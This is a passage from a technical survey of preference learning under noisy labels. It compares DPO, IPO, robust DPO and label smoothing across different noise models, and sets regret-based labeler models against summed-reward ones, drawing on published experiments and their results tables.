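| 1.7 billion, tilting | Noiseless | 0.989 | below 0.05 |
| 1.7 billion, tilting | Bradley-Terry | 0.953 | 1.00 |

Peak reward grew very slowly with the number of labels, whether the labels were noiseless or noisy. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a √M fit had an R² of only 0.80 with noiseless labels and 0.78 with noisy ones, and the tests rejected it in both cases.

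The evidence for the exact form is less robust. With Bradley-Terry labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's best-of-n results slightly better than √log M did (0.954 against 0.951), but the test could not distinguish the two fits. It could not distinguish them with noiseless labels either, so noise did not cause that ambiguity. The 1.7-billion-parameter proxy is a clearer example of lost statistical power. Under tilting, its results favored √log M over log M with noiseless labels but not with Bradley-Terry labels.

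The two forms are hard to distinguish because they nearly coincide over this range. If the curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise in reward. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels follow the law more closely only in larger datasets, where errors have more chance to average out.

A good fit also doesn't show how high the reward is, because a and b are estimated separately for each labeler. Halving every reward gain would leave R² unchanged if the scatter around the curve also halved. If the scatter stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.992 to about 0.97, so lower reward could explain part of the looser fit.

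Aouad and colleagues tabulate the fits but show the reward levels only as curves. A short calculation indicates how much such errors can reduce reward. If the reward gaps are normally distributed, an error rate of 33.6% implies that their standard deviation is about 0.92. A policy that picks the labeled winner of a single pair then gains about half the reward it would gain with a noiseless label. With uniform flips at the same error rate, it would gain only a third of the noiseless amount, because more of the errors would fall on pairs with large gaps. A reward model trained on many pairs could lose less by learning patterns that individual errors don't share.

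These constants matter when a developer decides how far to optimize. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows in proportion to log(pM), and this rule has the same form for noiseless and noisy labels. If noise moves the peak to a lower KL divergence, as in the earlier example, a budget tuned on noiseless labels would be too large for noisy ones. The developer would still know how quickly to expand the budget as the dataset grows, but would need realistic labels to choose its starting size.

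## DPO, IPO and robust losses under noiseless and flipped labels

Experiments on overoptimization usually train a reward model and then optimize a policy against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so any mismatch between its logistic loss and the labeler affects the policy directly. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the DPO loss, often because of an argument about noise, and have usually tested each one with the kind of noise the argument assumes.

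### How DPO follows from Bradley-Terry

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 from the same KL-penalized goal that PPO pursues. With a penalty λ and a starting model π_ref, called the reference policy, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, which cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt. The reward gap between a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l is therefore λh, where

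h = log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)].

In words, h is how far training has moved the log-odds of w over l. Putting λh into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, −log σ(λh). Most papers write β for λ, but λ is a penalty on the policy and is unrelated to the labeler's rationality coefficient.

With unlimited data, DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this holds even if the labels don't follow Bradley-Terry, provided that some finite reward fits them best, a condition that noiseless labels don't meet.

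### When one answer always wins

Azar and colleagues used this case to argue against DPO. Their argument has four steps:

1. Labelers prefer answer A to answer B every time.
2. Under Bradley-Terry, a probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap.
3. The best policy multiplies the reference odds of A over B by exp(gap/λ), which is infinite for every finite λ.
4. The policy therefore never gives answer B, however large the penalty is and however likely B was at the start.

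The cause is that log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the win probability itself, minus the same KL penalty. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2λ))²,

so each label pulls h toward a finite target, and a larger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference. If A and B start out equally likely and A always wins, IPO ends up choosing A 62% of the time with λ = 1 and 99.3% of the time with λ = 0.1. DPO chooses A every time with either penalty.

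Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in a small experiment. They labeled each pair among three answers once, following a single ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged on the top answer at every penalty they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was large.

They also claim that DPO and IPO pick different favorites among four answers because the first answer beats the second 99% of the time, but the probabilities they give don't support this. If all pairs are equally common, DPO's Bradley-Terry fit and IPO both rank answers by average win rate. The fourth answer beats each of the others 75% of the time and has the highest average, so with enough data both methods should favor it. In this setting, the two losses agree on the order but differ in how far they move the policy.

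### One label per pair hides the noise

Azar and colleagues point out that small samples have the same effect as the noiseless labeler in the first step of the argument. If labelers prefer A to B 80% of the time, five labels on that pair all agree 33% of the time, and three labels all agree 52% of the time. With one label per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%, whatever the noise model.

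A policy that learned each answer separately would thus become just as extreme with Bradley-Terry labels as with noiseless ones. If each answer also appears in only one pair, half of the answers lose their only comparison, and DPO would push their probabilities toward zero.

Language models generalize across similar answers, so the reward gap that DPO learns depends on the noise model. If a labeler makes Bradley-Terry errors, labels on similar pairs contradict one another. When 80% of those labels favor one type of answer, DPO's loss is lowest at a finite shared reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Noiseless labels that depend on features the model can recognize never contradict one another, so the gap can keep growing until training stops. An experiment with noiseless labels could therefore exaggerate IPO's advantage over DPO, especially if training is long.

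Azar and colleagues suggest that the two-stage method avoids the problem in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its score gaps finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation. Stopping DPO training early can give some of the same protection.

IPO's protection is also incomplete. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Halving both probabilities leaves h unchanged, and the freed probability can go to answers that nobody has compared.

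### IPO and DPO in later experiments

IPO has not done better than DPO in most later comparisons. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four language models with each loss, and DPO had the higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four.

| Model | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, 7B | 26.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-Base, 8B | 18.2% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B | 40.3% | 35.6% |
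| Gemma-2-Instruct, 9B | 70.4% | 62.6% |

These results suggest that DPO's weak regularization is seldom the main problem in ordinary training runs. They don't refute the argument about infinite gaps, because a benchmark win rate measures improvement on the reference policy but doesn't penalize drift from it, which IPO was designed to limit.

Textbooks nevertheless recommend IPO for noisy data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it more robust to noisy labels than DPO because a mislabeled pair has bounded influence. IPO does bound the gap at which training settles, but it doesn't bound the gradient. Under its squared loss, a wrong label's gradient with respect to h grows in proportion to the distance from the target, without limit, whereas under DPO it can at most double from its starting value.

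IPO does have a different advantage under uniform flips, in that a smaller λ can undo their effect on h. If a share p of the labels on a pair favor A, the IPO loss for that pair is lowest at h = (2p − 1)/(2λ). Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 − 2ε for every pair, so every h shrinks by the same factor. But h follows win probabilities instead of rewards, so true reward gaps of 1 and 6 give values of h that differ by a factor of only 2.2, with or without flips.

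### Correcting for flips at a known rate

Flipped labels make DPO underestimate large reward gaps more than small ones. Suppose 20% of a Bradley-Terry labeler's answers are flipped, much as econometricians model mislabeled data. At a true gap of 1, the probability that the recorded label favors the better answer falls from 73.1% to 63.9%, and DPO's logistic fit gives a gap of 0.57. At a true gap of 6, the probability falls from 99.8% to 79.9%, and the fitted gap is 1.38. The larger fitted gap is therefore only 2.4 times the smaller one, although the true ratio is 6.

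Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes this distortion. Let ℓ(w,l) be the DPO loss when w is the chosen answer, and ℓ(l,w) the loss with the label reversed. The robust DPO loss is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(w,l) − ε ℓ(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose w is the answer that the labeler chose before any flip. The dataset records this choice correctly with probability 1 − ε, and the loss is then the expression above. It records the reverse with probability ε, which swaps w and l in the formula. In the average, ℓ(w,l) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, and the two terms in ℓ(l,w) cancel. The average robust loss on flipped labels therefore equals the ordinary DPO loss on unflipped ones. The cancellation requires ε to be the true flip rate for every pair.

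Label smoothing, an older remedy that Eric Mitchell adapted to DPO in 2023, uses almost the same formula with a plus sign:

(1 − ε) ℓ(w,l) + ε ℓ(l,w).

This in effect flips the labels a second time. It stops the policy from becoming too confident in any single label and, like IPO, gives each label a finite target, but it compresses the gaps further. The table shows the gaps each loss would learn from unlimited labels when the true flip rate is 20%.

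| Loss | Assumed flip rate | True gap 1 | True gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| Label smoothing | 20% | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 10% | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Robust DPO | 20% | 1 | 6 |
| Robust DPO | 30% | 1.71 | infinite |

Assuming too low a flip rate corrects only part of the compression. Assuming too high a rate is worse, because the loss then has no minimum for easy pairs. For a true gap of 6, an assumed rate of 20.2% is already too high.

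The form of the errors matters as well as their rate. Suppose a Bradley-Terry labeler with no random flips makes 10% errors overall, and a researcher sets ε to 10%. The robust loss then treats these errors, which fall mostly on close pairs, as flips that are equally likely on every pair. As a result, it inflates a true reward gap of 1 to 1.32 and a true gap of 3 to infinity.

Robust DPO also can't recover the information lost to flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of ε, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO with clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%. With few labels, it may also encourage memorization. DPO's gradient shrinks once the policy agrees with a label, but the robust gradient keeps an extra weight of ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 at 40% flips. A flexible policy can therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely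 by fitting each label more strongly. The proofs rule this out by limiting the size of the policy's parameters.

### Robust DPO on movie reviews and human labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1, labeled 10,000 of them without error for training, and then flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average true reward of the trained models' reviews. SLiC is a loss that stops widening the gap between the two responses in a pair once it reaches a fixed margin.

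| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With flipped labels, robust DPO matched training on clean labels. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, since IPO was well ahead of DPO at 400 steps but behind it at 200 and 1,000. Applying the same correction to a separate reward model, followed by PPO, raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.87 for label smoothing.

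The flips in this test are exactly the ones the loss assumes. Before flipping, the labels are cleaner than the theory requires, because they come from a noiseless labeler and exclude close pairs. The robust DPO loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on noiseless labels, which Azar and colleagues criticized for having no finite solution. The movie task doesn't penalize the extreme policies this loss can produce, because a more extreme policy writes more positive reviews. The comparison also reports reward without KL divergence, so keeping the policy close to the reference model can lower a method's score but not raise it.

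Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's human preference data without adding any errors, which tests the method on noise they didn't design. They tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40% and found that 10% gave the best accuracy. Robust DPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. With GPT-2-large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The methods rank in the same order as in the simulation, but the paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

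The best flip rate is well below most estimates of the error rate in that dataset. One would expect this if people disagree mainly on close pairs, because a Bradley-Terry model already allows for that disagreement and only errors on clear pairs count as flips.

### Three noise models at the same error rate

None of these tests shows whether the form of the noise matters. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this in an early experiment, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summarization and dialogue, using pairs labeled by an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. They compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, Bradley-Terry errors, and normally distributed errors in the rewards, as in the Thurstone model.

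The three noise models were matched at error rates from 5% to 50% by adjusting each one on 1,000 examples. For a 20% error rate, the Bradley-Terry labeler needed a rationality coefficient of about 1.1 on summaries and 1.9 on dialogue.

The three noise models did similar harm at equal error rates. Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate over the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at a 45% error rate. A win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it could hide differences in how much reward the policies gained.

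The form of the noise changed which remedy worked. Gao, Alon and Metzler discarded pairs whose gold rewards were close, keeping those where a Bradley-Terry labeler would be at least 80% sure. This removed more than half of the data but consistently improved results under Bradley-Terry and Gaussian errors. It didn't help under uniform flips, because it left fewer pairs with the same error rate. A researcher who tested only on uniform flips would have rejected a filter that works well against the other two kinds of error. RIME, which looks for labels that contradict confident predictions, works better against uniform flips than against the other two.

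The filter measured closeness using the gold rewards, which no developer has, so a filter based on a learned reward model would probably help less. Stronger regularization, through a larger KL penalty or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), failed against all three kinds of noise.

Im and Li (2025) extended the comparison in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* with a theory covering DPO, IPO and SLiC under both uniform flips and Bradley-Terry errors. They assume that the model's internal representations of examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are compact and far apart, test accuracy stays close to perfect until the error rate nears 50%. If they overlap, the number of labels needed at error rate ε grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 20% to 40% errors requires about nine times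 as many labels.

Im and Li tested the theory on artificial clusters and then on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that express or reject a trait, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. They used the theory's two noise models at error rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy started to fall at higher error rates for traits whose clusters were farther apart. This pattern was similar across all three losses and both kinds of noise.

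The two noise models agree partly because the theory assumes compact clusters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every example in such a cluster has the same true reward gap, so a Bradley-Terry labeler makes errors at a nearly uniform rate. We therefore can't learn much from the theory about data that mix close and easy pairs. The theory also covers only whether the model ranks two answers correctly, so it wouldn't detect the compression of large gaps. Im and Li leave robust losses to future work.

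### Errors that depend on the example

Several newer methods drop the assumption of a single flip rate. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability depend on the lengths of the two answers, how surprising their wording is to the model, and the reward margin between them. If p is the policy's predicted probability of the recorded label, their loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

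where the method estimates ε for each pair during training. This works like a gradual version of a filter. Suppose ε is 20% and the policy gives a label only a 2% chance of being right. The label then has a weight of 0.06 in the update, compared with 0.98 under DPO and 1.31 under robust DPO. If the estimated ε exceeds 50%, the update reverses the label.

Researchers can't always tell flipped labels from real disagreement using the labels alone. If labelers choose A 60% of the time, they may clearly prefer A and have 40% of their labels flipped, or they may be nearly split with no flips. Xu and colleagues rely on their chosen features to distinguish these cases, and their experiments also use flips that depend on the example. Labelers who err for other reasons would be a harder test.

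*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* likewise assumes that error rates vary between examples, but it uses scores for single answers. Its method compares each example with others of similar meaning and leaves out those whose labels disagree with their neighbors' labels. With flipped labels in the training data and clean test data, it reduced the mean squared error on one dataset from 0.083 to 0.063. The best share of examples to keep was close to one minus the error rate, so the user still needs an estimate of that rate. The paper says the method may fail if errors follow a consistent pattern, because the neighbors would be wrong too.

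Other methods are designed to handle more kinds of noise than their tests include. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, but its main robustness test only swaps 5% to 30% of labels uniformly. PLC-DPO beat the alternatives at every rate. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flips up to 40% of labels and finds that the best version of its method uses an outside reward model. That model was not trained on the flipped labels, so part of this version's advantage comes from extra clean information.

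*PORT* tests its method under uniform flips and Bradley-Terry errors, both at 40%, and reports a consistent lead under each. Its guarantee requires the labelers' preferences to be less extreme than the policy's confidence, and a user can't directly observe whether this holds.

Cho and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests. Their method assumes no noise model. For each batch, it shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average gap between chosen and rejected answers, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps shrink most. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's data with either random flips or length-dependent flips that taught the model to favor shorter answers. One competitor was Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which handles label errors by optimizing the policy for unfavorable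 variations of the dataset.

When 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO, while the new method remained the most accurate. In a separate test with Mistral-7B and 20% random flips, Dr. DPO's win rate was 27.4%, close to the new method's 27.8%. Testing only with random flips would have made the two methods look almost equally robust.

Random label errors can do more damage than systematic ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded judgments hardly changed when the grades had a systematic shift, but got worse as more labels became random.

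The table summarizes how the noise in these tests relates to the noise each method or theory assumes.

| Work | Errors assumed | Errors tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Uniform flips of Bradley-Terry labels | Uniform flips of noiseless labels; human labels |
| Im and Li | Uniform flips; Bradley-Terry errors | The same two |
| Xu and colleagues | Flips that depend on the example | Flips that depend on the example |
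| *PLC-DPO* | Flips and ties | Uniform flips |
| *PORT* | Labelers less extreme than the policy | Uniform flips; Bradley-Terry errors |
| Cho and colleagues | None | Uniform flips; flips that depend on length |

Testing a method on the noise it assumes is a reasonable first step, because a proof about unlimited data doesn't guarantee that a neural network will benefit after 1,000 training steps, and a method that fails under its own assumptions can be discarded. The movie experiment gave a useful negative result. Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO even though the flips were uniform, as label smoothing assumes.

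Success under uniform flips is weak evidence that a method can handle other label errors, and comparisons under uniform flips favor methods that assume them. Dr. DPO's results show that a robust loss can perform worse than no correction when the errors share a pattern.

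## Labelers who judge by regret instead of summed reward

Most of the simulated labelers discussed so far compare the rewards that two options earn and differ only in how they make errors. The labeler in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead compares how much each segment loses relative to optimal behavior, but its errors are still logistic.

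### Two ways to score a segment

Suppose a segment passes through states s₀ to s_k and earns rewards r₀ to r_(k−1). Its summed reward, or partial return, is

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(k−1).

Let V*(s) be the total reward that an optimal agent would earn from state s onward. If every action has a predictable result, the segment's regret is

V*(s₀) − [r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(k−1) + V*(s_k)].

The first term is the most reward the agent could have earned from the start of the segment. The bracketed term is the reward it earned during the segment plus the most it can still earn afterward. Regret is zero if every action was optimal, and positive otherwise.

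If chance affects the results, regret is the sum of V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) over the steps, where Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each decision's regret depends on its expected results, so good or bad luck after the decision doesn't change it.

A summed-reward labeler prefers A to B with probability σ(sum(A) − sum(B)). A regret labeler prefers A with probability σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

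Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. The van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point for each coin, which it can collect only once, and gains 50 points for arriving. In segment A, the van drives three squares away from the destination and picks up two coins. In segment B, it drives three squares toward the destination. The best possible total from the start is 50 − 6 = 44, because the extra moves needed to fetch the coins would lose more points than the coins add.

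| | A: away, with two coins | B: toward the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −1 | −3 |
| Most the van can still earn | 41 | 47 |
| Best possible total | 40 | 44 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The summed-reward labeler picks A 88% of the time, while the regret labeler picks B 98% of the time. Changing β can't resolve this disagreement, because β controls only how consistently each labeler picks the segment it prefers. B-Pref's Myopic teacher also doesn't use a plain sum, but it only reweights rewards within the segment, whereas regret includes the reward the agent could get later.

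The two labelers agree if both segments start in the same state, every action has a predictable result, and the task ends with the segment. A comparison of two chatbot answers to one prompt meets these conditions if the conversation ends there. The choice between these labelers therefore does not affect most of the language model experiments described earlier. It matters most in tasks where nearly all the reward comes at the end, such as chess or reaching a goal quickly.

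### What unlimited labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues asked whether preference models are identifiable, meaning that unlimited labels on every possible pair of segments would always reveal a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

The regret model is provably identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments rank first. An action is optimal in a state exactly when one of these top-ranked segments takes that action in that state, so the ranking is enough to identify every optimal policy. The proof holds for noiseless labels and for any noise that leaves the segment with lower regret more likely to be preferred.

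Summed reward fails this test in three situations:

- **Noiseless labels.** Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has even odds of winning some prize or losing 10. A noiseless summed-reward labeler ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.
- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher sum. If each step originally cost 1 point, however, it now earns 1, and the agent should avoid finishing.
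- **Segments of one step.** Labels on single steps contain no information about how much future rewards should count relative to immediate ones.

In the gamble, the frequency of Bradley-Terry errors would in principle reveal the size of the prize. With β = 1, the labeler would prefer the safe action to a winning gamble about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. A researcher would need a very large dataset to see the difference. A noiseless regret labeler distinguishes the two prizes immediately, because it prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9.

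These proofs apply only to the environment where the labels were collected. They don't guarantee that the learned reward would lead to optimal behavior in a different one.

### Tests on simulated and human labels

Knox and colleagues also tested both models on limited data from 100 randomly generated delivery grids. They had a labeler of each type compare segments of three random moves, then fitted a reward to each labeler's answers using a method that assumed that labeler's type. Regret labels led to near-optimal behavior in more grids than summed-reward labels did at every dataset size, with and without noise.

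This experiment matched each learning method to its own labeler, so it compares how informative the two kinds of labels are. It doesn't measure the harm from assuming the wrong labeler. The noisy labelers used the same reward scale instead of the same error rate, which could favor whichever labeler has larger gaps between segments. But the noiseless results also favored regret, and error rates can't explain those.

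In the human test, participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game and then compared pairs of segments from it. After removing people who misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had taught the participants the true reward, they could calculate each model's prediction for every pair.

The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to average probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the participants' actual answers. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Participants could also answer that the segments were equally good, and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

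A more direct test compared pairs with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. So they were considering where each segment began and ended, which a summed-reward labeler ignores.

The choice of model mattered most with few labels. With about 18 to 91 labels, methods that assumed regret reached near-optimal behavior more often than the summed-reward method. With about 180 or more, both always reached it, although the regret methods usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had also collected extra pairs, including segments that ended early, specifically to address the summed-reward method's problem with tasks of varying length. Without those pairs, that method did worse than acting at random.

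### Reading regret labels as summed reward

If people judge by regret, most reward models have been trained on the false assumption that people judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) investigates why those models work anyway.

A reward model scores each step and predicts preferences from the sum of the scores. If the labels come from a regret labeler, the best-fitting scores are the optimal advantages, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). The advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In the delivery example, each move toward the destination scores 0, and the three moves away score −1, −1 and −2.

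Regret labels look exactly like labels from a summed-reward labeler whose true reward is the advantage. A flexible reward model that assumes summed reward can therefore fit them perfectly, so the fit gives no sign that the assumption is wrong. The 2022 study could distinguish the two labeler models only because the researchers already knew the true reward.

An agent that treats the advantage as a reward still behaves optimally, because its total reward can be at most zero and it reaches zero by choosing the best action every time. It may even learn faster, because the immediate score already reflects long-term consequences. Knox and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did learn faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

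The main danger is a constant error in the learned scores, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't correct. If the scores are slightly too high, the agent can earn unlimited reward by driving in circles. If they are too low, it may end the task as soon as possible, even when it should keep going.

Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same learned scores in 1,080 training runs on small grids. One agent treated the scores as rewards and planned ahead, while the other chose the action with the highest score in each state. Their performance differed in only 75 runs. Knox and colleagues had predicted which agent would do better based on whether driving in circles had a positive score and whether the best policy ended the task, and they were right in 73 of those 75 runs.

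The researchers suggest extending some training segments past the end of the task with steps that have zero reward. This brought the best score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

### Reading summed-reward labels as regret

The opposite mistake can do more damage. In the delivery example, a summed-reward labeler comparing single moves favors moving onto a coin, which scores 0, over moving toward the destination, which scores −1. A learner that assumes the labels reflect regret would treat the coin move as the better decision and send the van the wrong way.

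Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, constructed a case in which a person chose by summed reward but the learner assumed the choices were based on advantages. The learner inferred a reward function that conflicted with the person's preferences. A researcher who tested a regret-based method only on labels generated from regret would miss this problem.

The best-known method of this kind is Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. It uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its behavior varied as well as for earning reward. In that setting, A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s), where π* is the optimal policy and α sets the value of variety. Putting this into the regret labeler's formula, and leaving out discounting, gives the loss

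−log σ(α Σ log π(chosen actions) − α Σ log π(rejected actions)).

CPL can therefore train a policy on preferences between long segments, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is the special case in which each segment has one step and both segments start from the same state.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks with regret labels. They first trained an agent to succeed at each task every time, then used its value estimates to label each 64-step segment with its regret. Calculating regret is much harder than adding up rewards. Several ways of estimating it should have given the same answers but often disagreed, so the researchers chose the one that usually agreed best with the others.

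The main baseline, P-IQL, assumes that labels follow summed reward, learns a reward function from them, and then trains an agent on that function. The labeler therefore matched CPL's assumption but not P-IQL's. When observations were numerical and there was one comparison for every two segments, CPL did best on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same kind of labels, the two methods performed similarly on most tasks.

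Hejna and colleagues argue that the labels did not handicap P-IQL, since the advantage preserves the optimal policy and is easier to learn from. That is plausible in theory, but P-IQL had to learn the advantage from limited data. CPL also has fewer parts to train, which could explain its lead regardless of the labeler. Running both methods on the same segments with summed-reward labels would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiments did not include this.

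Hejna and colleagues used human labels on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 labels, so they trained a model to predict the person's preferences and used it to generate more labels for CPL. The table also includes Preference Transformer, which learns a reward with a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences.

| Method | Walker, medium-expert | Walker, replay | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, replay |
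|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 99.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 60.2 |
| Preference Transformer | 110.2 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
| CPL | 109.2 | 48.3 | 109.1 | 72.4 |

CPL beat P-IQL on three datasets but did much worse on Walker replay. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels there did not follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance. If so, the ranking of the two methods depends on how the labeler judges. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and nobody tested it by relabeling the same segments.

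The regret assumption remains in use. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and cites criticism of the summed-reward model as a reason.

### What the regret model demands of people

A regret labeler has to know what optimal behavior looks like. Few people could calculate this for a robot arm, and people who plan badly may misjudge it even in a simple game. Knox and colleagues acknowledged this problem and deliberately chose a game in which bad moves are obvious but the best ones are not. Regret still fitted better than summed reward, so people don't need to judge regret perfectly for the model to be useful.

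Chance creates another difficulty. In the gamble with a prize of 11, the expected gain is 0.5, so a regret labeler with β = 1 prefers the gamble to safety 62% of the time, even after seeing the gamble lose 10. Many people would probably judge by the outcome instead. The change in expected return captures this kind of judgment:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(k−1) + V*(s_k) − V*(s₀).

It equals the negative of regret when every action has a predictable result, but otherwise good luck also raises it. A labeler that uses it would almost always prefer the safe option to the losing gamble.

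Marklund and Van Roy's model relaxes the demand for optimal judgment. In their model, a person compares the bootstrapped return, which is the summed reward plus the value that the person expects to follow:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(k−1) + V(s_k).

V represents the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. If someone avoids a road because they wrongly think it is blocked, their choice can be explained in the model by that belief instead of a dislike of the road. Summed reward is the special case in which V is zero everywhere, so a learner that uses this model can still handle a summed-reward labeler. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this model with logistic noise.

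The regret model also takes a lot of computation to fit. Optimal behavior changes whenever the learned reward changes, so the learner has to recalculate regret each time. Knox and colleagues approximated regret using a fixed set of policies, and their reward had only six features. CPL avoids the repeated calculation, but it produces a policy instead of a reward function that could be reused elsewhere.

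### Training people to match the labeler

Researchers can try to make people's answers fit the preference model, rather than changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

In the first experiment, people saw each segment's summed reward or regret while comparing segments. This is a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the true reward. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practiced using it. In a follow-up, participants learned the method in the delivery game, then labeled segments from a space game with different rewards. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better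 decision-making?"

The table compares each group with a control group. The last column shows whether the group's labels led to a better learned reward when the learning method assumed the target model.

| Method | Target | People, target/control | Shift toward target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Summed reward | 39/42 | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Displaying the numbers | Regret | 43/42 | p < 0.01 | Better |
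| Training, same game | Summed reward | 10/10 | p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10/10 | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Summed reward | 10/10 | p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | None | Better |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 9/9 | p < 0.05 | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significant | Better |

Showing people the numbers and training them in the same game produced close agreement with the target model. Changing the question had a relatively small effect.

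After training, people's answers matched the summed-reward model more closely, but the reward learned from them led to worse behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of summed reward. So a close match between labeler and model is not enough if the labels lack information the learner needs.

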